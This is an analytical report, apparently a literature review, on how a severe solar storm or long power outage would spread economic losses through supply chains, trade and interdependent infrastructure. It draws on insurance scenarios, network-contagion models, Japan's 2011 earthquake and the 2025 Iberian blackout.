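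The result is therefore best read as the cost of a year-long power shortage from any cause, not of a storm like the one in 1989. In the model, the loss is proportional to the length of the shortage, so a one-month shortage would cost about $200 billion to $280 billion.

For a Carrington-scale storm, Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues estimate only the direct loss to the United States, $1.2 trillion over five months. They assumed that such a storm would be three times as strong as the 1989 storm and would therefore cover nine times the area. The revised Dst of −964 nT makes the Carrington storm only about 1.6 times as strong as the 1989 storm. Squaring the strength in the same way gives an area less than three times as large.

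Yin, Yuan and colleagues later modelled storms over the United Kingdom and put the GDP loss from a Québec-scale storm at 3.9% to 5.6%. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues found the same range for the world, so it was probably borrowed from them and should not be counted as independent support. Yin and colleagues' own range, 7.22% to 52.3%, is for storms expected once in 10,000 to 1,000,000 years.

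### One day without power in the United States

Oughton, Skelton and colleagues estimated the cost of a single day of blackout, so they did not have to guess how long one would last. They drew bands of magnetic latitude across the United States and assumed that every state whose centre of population lay inside a band lost all its power and GDP for the day. The losses below are in billions of 2011 dollars.

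| Magnetic latitude of the blackout | Share of US population | Direct loss | Indirect loss in the US | Loss abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.25° to 57.75° | 8% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 47.25° to 52.75° | 44% | 19.7 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 42.4 |
| 42.25° to 47.75° | 23% | 8.6 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 18.7 |
| 42.25° to 57.75° | 66% | 28.2 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 48.5 |

On average, 49% of the loss is direct, 39% falls on American firms outside the blackout, and 12% falls abroad. Among foreign countries, China and Canada lose most, followed by Mexico. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025), a study of New Zealand's grid, similarly attributes more than half of a loss of up to NZ$8.36 billion to supply chains.

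The widest blackout causes a smaller indirect loss in the United States than the one that covers 44% of the population, because more of the suppliers and customers are without power and their losses count as direct. Oughton, Skelton and colleagues also capped the total loss at US GDP, a limit the widest blackout reaches.

An average of 12% of the loss abroad is far below the half that Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues found, and the two-industry example suggests why. Oughton, Skelton and colleagues combined the Leontief model, which follows lost orders back to suppliers, with the Ghosh model, which follows lost deliveries forward to customers. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) describes these two methods as the usual pair.

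When industry 1's output falls by 10 units, it orders 1 unit less from industry 2 and delivers 2 units less to it. In the Ghosh model, the smaller delivery lowers industry 2's output by 2 units. Industry 1 then loses a further 0.2 units, which brings the total loss to 13.2. Industry 2 loses 3 of these units, or 23%. If instead all buyers share the shortage and each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, industry 2 loses 10 units, half of the total.

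In the Ghosh model, an industry that loses a tenth of one input can keep most of its production going, whereas under the rule used by Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues it must cut all production by a tenth. Neither is right for all industries. A bakery can change its packaging within a day, but it cannot bake without flour. The foreign share of the loss could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates, and it should rise as stocks run out.

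Even the smaller indirect losses look too large for a single day. In the blackout that covers 44% of the population, the states that lose power produce just under half of US output, yet the country loses 91% of its daily GDP. For that to happen, almost every business with power would have to stop on the same day as those without it. But most firms hold some stock, and many can deliver a day late. Oughton, Skelton and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound and say that stocks and substitutes need more research.

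### What changes when the economy can adjust

Oughton, Copic and colleagues estimated the cost of the same blackouts in two ways in *Helios Solar Storm Scenario* (2016). They wrote the scenario at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies as a test for insurers, not as a prediction. Its three versions differ in how many American transformers the storm damages and how long repairs take. In all three, only the United States loses power.

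The researchers first used an input-output table, which did not let the economy adjust to the blackouts. They then entered the blackouts into a model of the world economy from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, in which central banks change interest rates and people resume spending when the power returns. They used it to compare world GDP over five years with what it would have been without the storm.

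| Version | People who lose power at first | Time until 95% have it back | Loss without adjustment (share outside the US) | Five-year loss with adjustment (share outside the US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 million | 3 days | $474 billion (12%) | $141 billion (4%) |
| Middle | 145 million | 3 months | $1,532 billion (12%) | $576 billion (44%) |
| Severe | 145 million | 5 months | $2,693 billion (12%) | $1,067 billion (43%) |

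The summary of *Helios* gives the world range with adjustment as $140 billion to $613 billion, but $613 billion is the American loss alone.

The second estimate of the loss by Oughton, Copic and colleagues is 60% to 70% lower than their first, but much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the initial shock, not from the economy adjusting afterwards. For the first estimate, they assumed that output falls by the full share of people without power. For the second, they assumed that output and consumption fall by only half that share.

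Without adjustment, the foreign share of the loss is 12% in every version, because an input-output model multiplies losses of any size by the same factors. With adjustment, the share is small when most people get their power back within days, and more than 40% when the shortage lasts for months.

In the mild version, China, Japan, Russia and Brazil gain slightly, with China gaining $2.8 billion over five years. Oughton, Copic and colleagues suggest that buyers may switch from American producers to those countries. The extra sales would be a real gain, unlike Russia's unsold oil in the work of Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues, and the switch would also help the buyers.

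The figures for individual countries are less reliable. In the severe version, India loses 0.48% of its five-year GDP and Canada 0.26%, although Canada trades far more with the United States. The input-output table instead puts China, Canada and Mexico at the top. Because the ranking changes this much with the method, it is a poor guide to which countries are most exposed.

### The current Lloyd's scenario

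Lloyd's and the same Cambridge centre published a newer scenario in March 2025, with an estimated worldwide loss of $2.4 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2025). That figure is an average across three levels of severity, weighted by probability, with losses ranging from $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion. The highest loss is 1.4% of world GDP over the five years, or about 7% of a single year's GDP.

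*Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, models a storm that strikes many regions at once, with average losses of $755 billion for North America, $697 billion for Europe, $428 billion for Greater China and $375 billion for Asia Pacific. The researchers rated the exposure and vulnerability of individual cities, partly by expert judgement, and added up the results by country. They included disruption to satellites and transport as well as to power.

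*Shining a light on solar storms*, also from Lloyd's, matches each level to a historical storm. The lowest level corresponds to the 1989 storm, with less than a week of disruption. The middle level corresponds to the 1859 storm, with more than a week of disruption, and the highest corresponds to the eruption that missed the Earth in 2012, with several weeks.

Those matches are weak. Lloyd's itself puts the damage and lost revenue from the 1989 storm at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in Québec, far less than the $1.2 trillion loss matched to it. The economy is larger and more dependent on satellites now, but that can hardly explain a more than thousandfold difference. For comparison, a week-long blackout affecting two-thirds of the US population would cost about $340 billion at the daily rate Oughton, Skelton and colleagues calculated. The 2012 eruption is also a doubtful choice for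 the highest level, since the newest calculation suggests it would have caused a weaker storm than the one in 1989.

Lloyd's multiplies the loss by the chance of the event to get an expected loss of $17 billion, which implies a chance of about 0.7% in five years. That is close to the statistical estimates for a Carrington-scale storm. But a storm as strong as the one in 1989 comes about once every 43 years, an 11% chance in five years. If each one cost $1.2 trillion, the loss at Lloyd's lowest level, the expected loss from those storms alone would be about $130 billion. The lowest level must therefore represent a storm much rarer than a repeat of 1989.

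### Which assumption explains the spread

| Estimate | Storm | Length of outage | Area that loses power | Effects counted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Carrington-scale | 16 days to 1–2 years | US, 20–40 million people | Losses inside the US | $0.6–2.6 trillion |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues | Footprint of the 1989 storm | 1 year, up to 10% of supply | The Americas, Europe or East Asia | Direct losses and world supply chains | $2.4–3.4 trillion |
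| Oughton, Skelton and colleagues | Extreme | 1 day | US, 8–66% of people | Direct losses and world supply chains | $7–48.5 billion |
| *Helios*, without adjustment | Carrington-scale | Days to months for most, up to a year for the last | US, 90–145 million people at first | Direct losses and world supply chains | $0.5–2.7 trillion |
| *Helios*, with adjustment | Carrington-scale | As above | As above | World GDP over five years | $0.14–1.07 trillion |
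| Lloyd's, 2025 | 1989, 1859 or 2012 | Under a week to several weeks | Many regions at once | Power, satellites, transport and supply chains over five years | $1.2–9.1 trillion |
| Oughton, Bor and colleagues | 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year | 1 day | US, 3.5–5 million people | Direct losses and supply chains | $1.2–1.8 billion |

The American estimates based on input-output tables differ mainly in how many people lose power and for how long. Before adjustment, the loss in all three versions of *Helios* is about $290 per person without power per day. The same figure is between $230 and $300 for the four blackouts in the 2017 study, and about $360 for the 2026 estimate.

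These models therefore give broadly similar costs for a day without power but differ in how many such days they predict. The severe version of *Helios* costs almost six times as much as the mild one because it has almost six times as many person-days without power. Better economics would do little to narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from engineering. The British estimate by Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues follows the same pattern, since better forecasts reduce the loss by saving transformers.

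The choice of which effects to count matters less, but it still changes the estimate. In *Helios*, adding supply chains roughly doubles the direct loss, and allowing for adjustment then cuts that total by well over half. In reply to Hapgood, Schulte in den Bäumen pointed out that the 2013 Lloyd's estimate covers only losses inside the struck country, so its similarity to some of the worldwide totals is partly a coincidence. The 2025 Lloyd's scenario is the hardest to compare because it changes the area, the kinds of disruption and the method at once.

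### What fixed recipes leave out

Models that assume firms use inputs in fixed proportions leave out firms' ability to use up stocks, find another supplier or work overtime once the power is back. Firms can do these things most easily when the disruption is short, so the models probably overstate the cost of a blackout that lasts a day or two.

Fixed recipes can also make a model understate losses. An input-output table measures each input by its price, which is a poor guide to how badly a factory needs it. A carmaker cannot sell a car without door locks, however little they cost. In the Ghosh model, though, losing a cheap part causes only a small loss, and a threshold based on cost can leave the part out altogether.

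Another problem is that a constant $290 per person per day makes the hundredth day without power cost the same as the first. As a blackout continues, stocks run out, backup generators need fuel, and firms with no income begin to close. Some losses would shrink as people improvised, but a blackout lasting months would probably cost more per day than one lasting hours.

The models also leave out most of the human harm. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues assume no deaths because no solar storm is known to have killed anyone. That assumption is reasonable for the storm itself but not for a year without enough electricity. Oughton, Skelton and colleagues exclude civil unrest, spoiled goods and damaged equipment. *Helios* describes looting, food shortages and deaths among people who depend on medical care, but its model of the world economy represents them only through a fall in confidence.

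Because of these errors, the estimated loss of $7 billion to $48.5 billion for a one-day blackout is probably too high, while the estimate of $2.7 trillion for a blackout lasting months could be too low, even if such a blackout is unlikely.

### Why the foreign share is not the cost of trade

If half of the loss falls abroad, that does not necessarily mean trade has doubled the damage. In the two-industry example, when all buyers share the shortage, the total loss is 17, of which 9 is a loss of product 2. If consumers in each country buy only what their own industry makes, and industry 2 is in a different country from the power cut, 53% of the loss falls abroad. If both industries are in the same country, none of the loss falls abroad, but the total is still 17.

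Modelling the same storm without trade shows what trade adds. Two equal countries each make 50 units of each product for themselves. As before, a power cut in one of them removes 10 units of industry 1's output, which falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40. With no foreign supplier to fill the gap, everything else in that country also falls by a fifth, and its consumption drops from 85 to 68. The total loss is 17, the same as with trade, but one country bears all of it.

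If the power cut instead affects both of that country's industries equally, each falls from 50 to 45 and the country loses 8.5. Trade would then have doubled the loss, because specialisation had put the world's entire supply of product 1 in the country that lost power. A foreign share of 53% can therefore occur whether trade adds nothing to the damage or accounts for half of it.

Schulte in den Bäumen, Oughton and their colleagues modelled only trade as it was in 2011, so their results cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. Their method is also biased against trade, because it counts the losses that spread through trade links but almost none of the help that comes through them. A world input-output table fixes the country each input comes from, so in the model a German firm that loses its American supplier cannot buy the same part from Korea.

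That help could be large. If the unstruck country in the example had 10 units of spare capacity in industry 1 and could ship the product in time, it could replace all the output lost in the power cut, and nobody would have to consume less.

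## Network theory on when links absorb shocks and when they spread them

A foreign supplier with spare capacity could make up the whole loss in the last example, but only if the same storm had not cut off its power too. Network theorists study the general problem of how far a failure spreads through linked parts. Several of their results contain a threshold at which links switch from mostly absorbing damage to mostly spreading it.

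### Backups and common causes

Suppose that a system needs ten components, and that each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. The system works only if all ten do, so its chance of failing is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, which argues that growing technological complexity could eventually make collapse likely, applies this arithmetic to farming. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow from a neighbour because bad luck seldom struck both farms at once. A modern farm may also need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and so do the farms around it. The farmers who stopped planting corn when GPS was disrupted in May 2024 could not turn to their neighbours for a working signal, because they all relied on the same satellites.

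A link to another system can add another component that must work, but it can also supply a backup. If each of the ten components has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and so does its backup, independently, both fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. The whole system's yearly chance of failing drops to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that disables a component and its backup together, the system's chance of failing rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%. A second backup for every component would hardly help, because the same event would disable that one too.

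A solar storm is such an event for similar transformers close together, but much less so for distant ones, because its ground effects depend on latitude, geology and grid layout. To see how much distance matters, suppose that a great storm has a 1% chance of occurring in a year and, if it does, a 50% chance of disabling each of the ten components.

- If the backups are nearby and face the same 50% risk, at least one component and its backup fail together in 94% of such storms. The system's yearly chance of failing is then about 1.0%.
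- If the backups are in a distant region where the risk is 2%, that happens in only 9.6% of such storms, and the yearly chance is about 0.2%.

Distant backups therefore restore most of the protection lost to the common cause. Satellites are an exception because each one may serve users on several continents, who all lose service if a particle storm disables it.

### Two networks that need each other

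Backups are also less independent than they look if the systems behind them rely on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version published in *Nature*, 2010) models two such networks. In its example, a power grid needs a communication network for control, and the communication network needs the grid for electricity.

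Each node in one network depends on one node in the other. Some nodes fail at the start, and their partners fail with them. The failures break the first network into pieces, and only the largest piece, the main cluster, keeps working. Nodes in the second network whose partners are outside the main cluster also stop, and the second network then breaks up. The process repeats until no more nodes are cut off.

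If links join nodes at random, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) for a single network

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))² for the interdependent pair

where p is the share that survives the initial failure and k is the average number of links per node within each network. The bracket is the chance that a node still has a link to the main cluster. In the interdependent pair a node needs such a link in both networks, which is why the bracket is squared.

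That square changes how the system fails. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a main cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed. The pair looks only moderately worse until just under 39% have failed, and then it collapses completely. In general, the single network's threshold is p = 1/k and the pair's is p = 2.4554/k. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes near this point, some runs kept a large working cluster and others lost everything.

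They also found that a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, although hubs protect a single network against random failures. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

Experimenters have reproduced the abrupt collapse in the laboratory with coupled layers of superconducting material, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025). It is much less clear whether a power grid would collapse this way, because the model assumes that no node has a backup and that any group of nodes cut off from the main cluster stops working. In practice, many telephone exchanges have batteries, and a town with its own power station can sometimes keep running alone.

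*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a set of lecture notes on the model, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. If the share of dependent nodes is q, one of the two brackets in the equation becomes (1 − qe^(−kP)), and the collapse is no longer sudden once q is below a third. With four links per node and a quarter of nodes dependent, the working cluster shrinks smoothly and vanishes only when two-thirds of the nodes fail at the start. Batteries and generators could therefore turn an abrupt collapse into a gradual decline, for as long as their charge or fuel lasts.

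The pattern of links is also a poor guide to how electricity behaves. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines according to the laws of physics and can overload one far away. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that purely topological models, which consider only the pattern of links, can mislead for reasons like this. Its model lets components run at reduced capacity as well as fail outright.

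### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Economists studying banks found a threshold of a different kind. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modelled n banks that owe one another money. Each normally earns a, and must pay v to outsiders such as depositors, staff and the tax authority before it repays other banks. The difference, a − v, is its slack. If one bank suffers a loss, the critical size is

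ε* = n(a − v)

which is the slack of all the banks added together. Below ε*, the safest arrangement is for every bank to lend equally to every other, because they share the loss and each can bear its part. Above ε*, the same arrangement makes every bank fail.

Take ten banks that each earn 30, owe 28 to outsiders and owe 40 to other banks. Each has a slack of 2, so the threshold is 20. The number of banks that fail depends on how they are linked:

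| Shock | Ring, each bank owing only the next | All ten linked | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank loses 15 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| One bank loses 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Two banks lose 15 each | 10 | 10 | 5 or 10 |

Full linkage is best for the small shock, but separate groups are best for the large one. The failed group's outside creditors absorb part of the loss, which protects the other group.

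The last row is the most relevant to a solar storm. Two losses of 15 do far more harm than one, because the banks that would have shared the first loss must also cope with the second. With p simultaneous shocks, the critical size of each falls to n(a − v)/p. A storm that strikes many places at once can therefore push a well-connected system over the threshold even if it could easily have absorbed each local loss alone. In the two separate groups, five banks fail if both losses are in the same group and all ten fail if each group has one, so separation helps only if some groups are outside the storm's reach.

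Supply chains differ somewhat from debt. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when losses pass along links in proportion, as in simple models of production, the density of links makes no difference to stability. A threshold appears only when losses cause a failure, such as a bank defaulting or a factory shutting for lack of a part. The standard Leontief and Ghosh calculations assume proportional losses, so doubling the shock exactly doubles the loss and they cannot show a tipping point.

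### How many partners, and how much depends on them

*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012; final version 2014) distinguishes two ways of being "more connected", integration and diversification. Integration is how much an organisation depends on others, and diversification is how many others it spreads that dependence across. A country that imports half its medicines is more integrated than one that imports a tenth, and it is more diversified if the medicines come from eight countries instead of two.

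In their model, organisations own shares in one another. If an organisation's value drops below a set level, it fails and loses the rest of its value, which lowers the value of its shareholders. They simulated 100 organisations, each half-owned by the others and able to survive a fall of up to 7% in its value, then wiped out one organisation's own assets and counted the failures.

When each organisation was linked to three others or fewer, less than 20% of organisations failed, because the network was in separate pieces. Large cascades occurred when each was linked to about 5 to 15 others. With more links than that, the cascades shrank again, because no organisation had a large enough stake in any other to be ruined by its failure. Moderate diversification can therefore be worse for the whole system than very little.

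Integration also has a dangerous middle range. Raising the share that others own from 10% to 50% made cascades larger. At much higher levels the first failure became less likely, since each organisation then relied less on its own assets. For large networks, they proved that a wide cascade requires roughly

c(1 − c) ≥ m

where c is the share of each organisation that others own and m is the fraction of its value that it can lose and still survive. If m is 7%, a single failure cannot spread widely when c is below about 8% or above about 92%. Between those limits it spreads if the number of owners is also in the middle range.

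That result depends on one investment being able to offset another. A shareholder can offset a loss on one company with gains on nine others, but a carmaker cannot make up for missing engines with extra tyres. The carmaker can diversify by adding a second engine supplier, but every new part that the car cannot run without gives it one more way to fail.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled such essential inputs. Each firm needs m of them and has n possible suppliers for each, and each supply relationship works with probability x. If a share r of the firms at one stage of production can operate, the share at the next stage is

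[1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ]ᵐ

In a very long chain, output collapses suddenly when x falls below a critical value, which they call a precipice. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

| Essential inputs | Possible suppliers of each | Critical reliability of a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 65% |

Adding an essential input makes a supply chain more fragile, while adding a supplier for each input makes it much less fragile. If each firm needs two essential inputs and has two suppliers for each, 86% of firms can operate when supply relationships are 85% reliable, but almost none can at 84%.

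However, the fall is that sudden only in an extremely long chain. In a chain of realistic length, the share of firms still operating would drop steeply but more gradually as reliability declined. After ten stages, 83% of firms would still be operating at 84% reliability, but hardly any would at 75%.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc show that, under some conditions, firms spend enough on reliability to protect themselves against isolated failures, but stop at a level where a small shock to every relationship between firms at once would bring down the network. A planner who cared about total output would never stop at that level.

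Cheap transport can eliminate suppliers. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2024), falling transport costs lead countries to specialise until each good comes only from its cheapest source. Production can then fail in fewer places, but each failure does more harm. Suppose any factory has a 1% chance of stopping. If two factories share the market, there is about a 2% chance of losing half the supply and almost no chance of losing it all. If one factory serves everyone, there is a 1% chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, so in this example specialisation changes only how the losses are distributed.

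The harm also depends on how long buyers have had to adapt. Elliott and Jackson consider a 5% disruption to the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, buyers adapt and the cost is about $25 billion, or 5% of what they spent on circuits. In the short run, manufacturers cannot finish the goods that need the missing circuits. All the goods that use circuits are worth about $5 trillion, so losing 5% of them costs about $250 billion, ten times as much.

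### What real networks of firms show

The models above use invented networks. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used a real one, which they rebuilt from Ecuador's tax records for 2015. It contains 86,385 firms and 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. They simulated failures of single firms and of pairs, and compared the two with the ratio

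α = loss when both firms fail together / sum of the losses when each fails alone

If α is 1, losses simply add up. Among two million pairs chosen at random, most had an α close to 1 and only 0.14% had an α above 4. On average, failing together made the loss 0.71% larger. Isolated accidents in this network are therefore unlikely to combine into something much worse.

A targeted search found 28 extreme exceptions, pairs of firms whose joint failure would stop more than 90% of the country's output, although neither firm would stop more than 10% alone. In the worst case, the separate losses added up to 0.36% and the joint loss was 94%, which makes α about 257.

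Such amplification occurs because customers run out of alternatives. In the simulation, a failed supplier matters in proportion to its share of what its industry can still produce. A firm with 5% of the market is easy to replace while the other 95% is operating, but not if most of its competitors have stopped too. In the supply network of Ecuador's seafood industry, one cargo-handling firm's failure cut output by 6.5% and another's cut it by 0.2%, but when both failed, output fell by 35%.

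A solar storm strikes a region, and firms in the same industry often cluster together, so a storm is more likely than a series of random accidents to disable both a supplier and its alternatives. The Ecuador result supports the concern about simultaneous shocks raised by the bank model, although Fialkowski and colleagues did not simulate a storm.

The sizes of these losses are much less reliable. In the same model, the failure of any one of 64 firms could stop more than 80% of national output. That is hard to believe, since large firms sometimes close without halting most of an economy. The tax data show how much firms paid each other, but not which products they bought, how much stock they held or what they could import. Fialkowski and colleagues accept that such cascades might take months, in which case their results would be an upper bound.

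Evidence for the general pattern extends beyond Ecuador. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), which describes software for this type of calculation, reports that nationwide networks of firms contain a small core whose failure would be especially damaging. It also cites work in which changing who buys from whom lowers the risk. But those studies use the same cascade model, so their agreement does not confirm the size of the losses.

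*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) looked for evidence of spreading in real events. It used news and other sources to record which of 50 global risks, such as financial crises and cyberattacks, were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. A model in which active risks could trigger others fitted the record better than one in which every risk arose independently. That is some evidence that crises spread, but two risks with a common cause would also tend to appear close together. The model took its links between risks from expert opinion, so the result is little guide to how strongly a blackout would affect trade.

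### Which side of the threshold the world economy is on

Nobody has the data to say whether links would absorb or spread a shock across the world economy as a whole. To apply the bank model, researchers would need to know the spare capacity for each important product and how long it takes to ship. For the model of interdependent networks, they would need the share of power stations and communication sites that cannot run without each other, and how long their backups last. For supply chains, they would need to know how many inputs are essential, who else supplies each one, and where those suppliers are relative to a storm.

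Tax records cover only part of the production network and usually stop at the border. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) estimates the links missing from such data and then simulates how failures would spread. This is useful for measuring typical risks, but an estimated network could easily miss the dangerous pairs if there are only a handful among billions.

Whether links absorb or spread the shock probably depends on the product. The latest American estimate is that a severe storm would cut off power to about 5 million people, less than 2% of the population. Producers elsewhere could probably replace most of the lost output. But there is already almost no spare capacity for making large transformers, as the long waits for new ones show. A blackout lasting months across both North America and Europe would probably exhaust the spare capacity for many other products as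 well.

### Stocks, repairs and cutting links

In most of these models, a cascade continues without repairs until nothing more can fail. Stocks give repair crews time to stop the cascade. Suppose that every firm in a chain holds ten days' supply and that the first supplier stops for 30 days. Its customer runs out on day 10 and is idle for 20 days. The next firm runs out on day 20 and is idle for ten. The firm after that would run out on day 30, just as deliveries resume, so it never stops. If every firm held only one day's supply, that same firm would be idle for 27 days and the disruption would travel 29 stages down the chain.

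Whether a cascade spreads therefore depends on how long the outage lasts compared with how long the stocks along the chain last. Like input-output tables, the models overstate the damage from a short blackout if they leave out stocks. During a long blackout, firms also have time to find new suppliers or redesign their products.

People can also cut links on purpose. The bank model suggests that the best network would be densely linked in ordinary times and split into groups when a very large shock hit. A power grid can come close to this, because circuit breakers act in a fraction of a second and operators can reconnect the regions later. Québec's direct-current links probably had a similar effect in 1989.

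Trade is harder to split in this way. A government that bans exports of a scarce part may protect its own factories, but it deprives other countries of a supplier and can cause the shortage their governments feared. A region where the storm has already burnt out a transformer will need to be reconnected so that it can import power and then a replacement.

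## What other disruptions show about open and connected economies

Researchers have measured or modelled how far the damage from past earthquakes, floods and ordinary blackouts spread through the supply chains and infrastructure of modern economies, and how much trade helps to contain such losses.

### Japanese firms after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-east Japan, causing a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. Most of the damage was in four coastal prefectures, which produce about 4.6% of Japan's output. Growth there was 2.2 percentage points lower than the year before. That drop alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

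Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) tested whether supply chains explain the difference. They used a credit-reporting agency's records on 750,237 firms, including lists of their suppliers and customers. Of these firms, 20,861 had their headquarters in the disaster area. They counted how many links separated every other firm from that group. A customer of a firm in the group is one link away, and that customer's own customers are two links away.

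They then compared the sales growth of firms at each distance with that of firms at least five links away in the same prefecture and industry. They left out every firm based in the four prefectures, so that the effects of damaged roads and ports there would not be mistaken for supply-chain effects. The table gives the shortfall in sales growth in the year after the earthquake, in percentage points.

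| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Customers' side | Suppliers' side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Two checks make it likely that the links caused these losses. Sales growth in the groups had not differed significantly before the earthquake, and the effect disappeared when Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real links with random ones. The size of the losses is less certain. Single-plant firms one link away had a shortfall of 2.3 points, so part of the larger figure may come from companies that owned damaged factories. Firms five links away are also relatively isolated and may have responded differently to other events that year.

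Firms in western Japan with links to the disaster area lost sales even though the west kept its normal electricity supply. Japan's grid is divided, running at 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west. The western losses suggest that power shortages alone do not explain the pattern, although firms near the disaster area lost electricity as well as suppliers.

The divided grid also limited how much power the west could send. Converters between the two halves could carry only 1.2 gigawatts (GW), while the east was 7.3 GW short. That shortfall was about 3% of the whole country's generating capacity, but the east bore most of it, with rolling blackouts in March and a compulsory 15% cut in large users' consumption during the summer.

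Carvalho and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy with a model in which the disaster destroys about a third of the capital of firms in the area. In the model, Japan's growth falls by 0.47 percentage points. It falls by only 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area have no suppliers or customers outside it, so these links more than double the loss. The actual slowdown of about 0.4 points is close to the first figure, but this is weak confirmation because Japan's growth had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over the previous decade. The comparison between the economy with and without links also covers only one year's growth and leaves out whatever the links had added to output before the earthquake.

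How much a firm loses when a supplier fails depends on how easily it can use something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, a 10% rise in the price of one input relative to another leads firms to buy about 10% less of it relative to the other. Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.18 over a year. They cite estimates of 0.20 to 0.62 over three months and 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The estimates come from different countries and kinds of input, but they suggest that a firm with no alternative now may well find one within a few years.

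The Japanese records cover only links within Japan. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, whose study produced the three-month estimates, found that American affiliates of Japanese multinationals also suffered large drops in output in the months after the earthquake.

Carvalho and colleagues also applied their model to a possible future earthquake in Tokai, part of Japan's industrial heartland. In the model, growth falls by 0.48 percentage points if the damaged area contains 27,812 firms and by 2.17 points if it contains 95,640. The wider disaster hits 3.4 times as many firms but reduces growth by 4.5 times as much, perhaps partly because the extra firms are larger.

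### How failures of basic services multiply

Losses usually take days or weeks to travel down a supply chain, but a power cut can stop trains and water pumps within minutes. Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024) modelled this faster spread in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, simulating 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. Their model estimates which infrastructure each event damages, how the failures spread to systems that depend on it, and how many people lose a service.

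Mühlhofer and colleagues attribute 64% to 89% of the service disruptions to cascades. If cascades cause a share c of all disruptions, the total is 1/(1 − c) times the direct disruption. Their range therefore implies a total 2.8 to 9 times the direct disruption, and the fivefold increase in the paper's title corresponds to a share of 80%. In nearly three-quarters of the events, services also failed outside the area the flood or cyclone struck. The number of people who lost a service was up to ten times the number physically affected by the hazard.

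These disruptions are simulated. The model uses general rules about which services depend on others, because nobody has mapped every hospital's power supply in 30 countries. If a rule ignores a backup generator, the model will wrongly count some patients as cut off. The dependencies are also mostly domestic, so the results concern interdependence, not globalisation.

*Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation* (Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues, 2026) compared several floods and storms and found that disruption repeatedly spread from energy, water and transport to other sectors. Those three were also disrupted by failures that began elsewhere, as were health care, food supply, public administration and digital services.

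A solar storm would disrupt electricity first, but the multiplier for floods does not apply to it. A flood wrecks roads and buildings directly, whereas a solar storm damages little except electrical systems and satellites, so nearly every hospital or water pump that stopped would have failed through a cascade. Even floods and cyclones disrupt services in different patterns, according to *Flood and Wind-Induced Basic Service Disruptions across the Globe* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2023).

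### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

During the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, links between countries spread the failure across one border, barely carried it across another, and then helped restore power. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Power Technology reports that 35,000 passengers had to leave stranded trains, and that internet traffic fell by 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal.

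ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from unaffected countries, to investigate the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the first European blackout caused by a cascade of excessive voltage.

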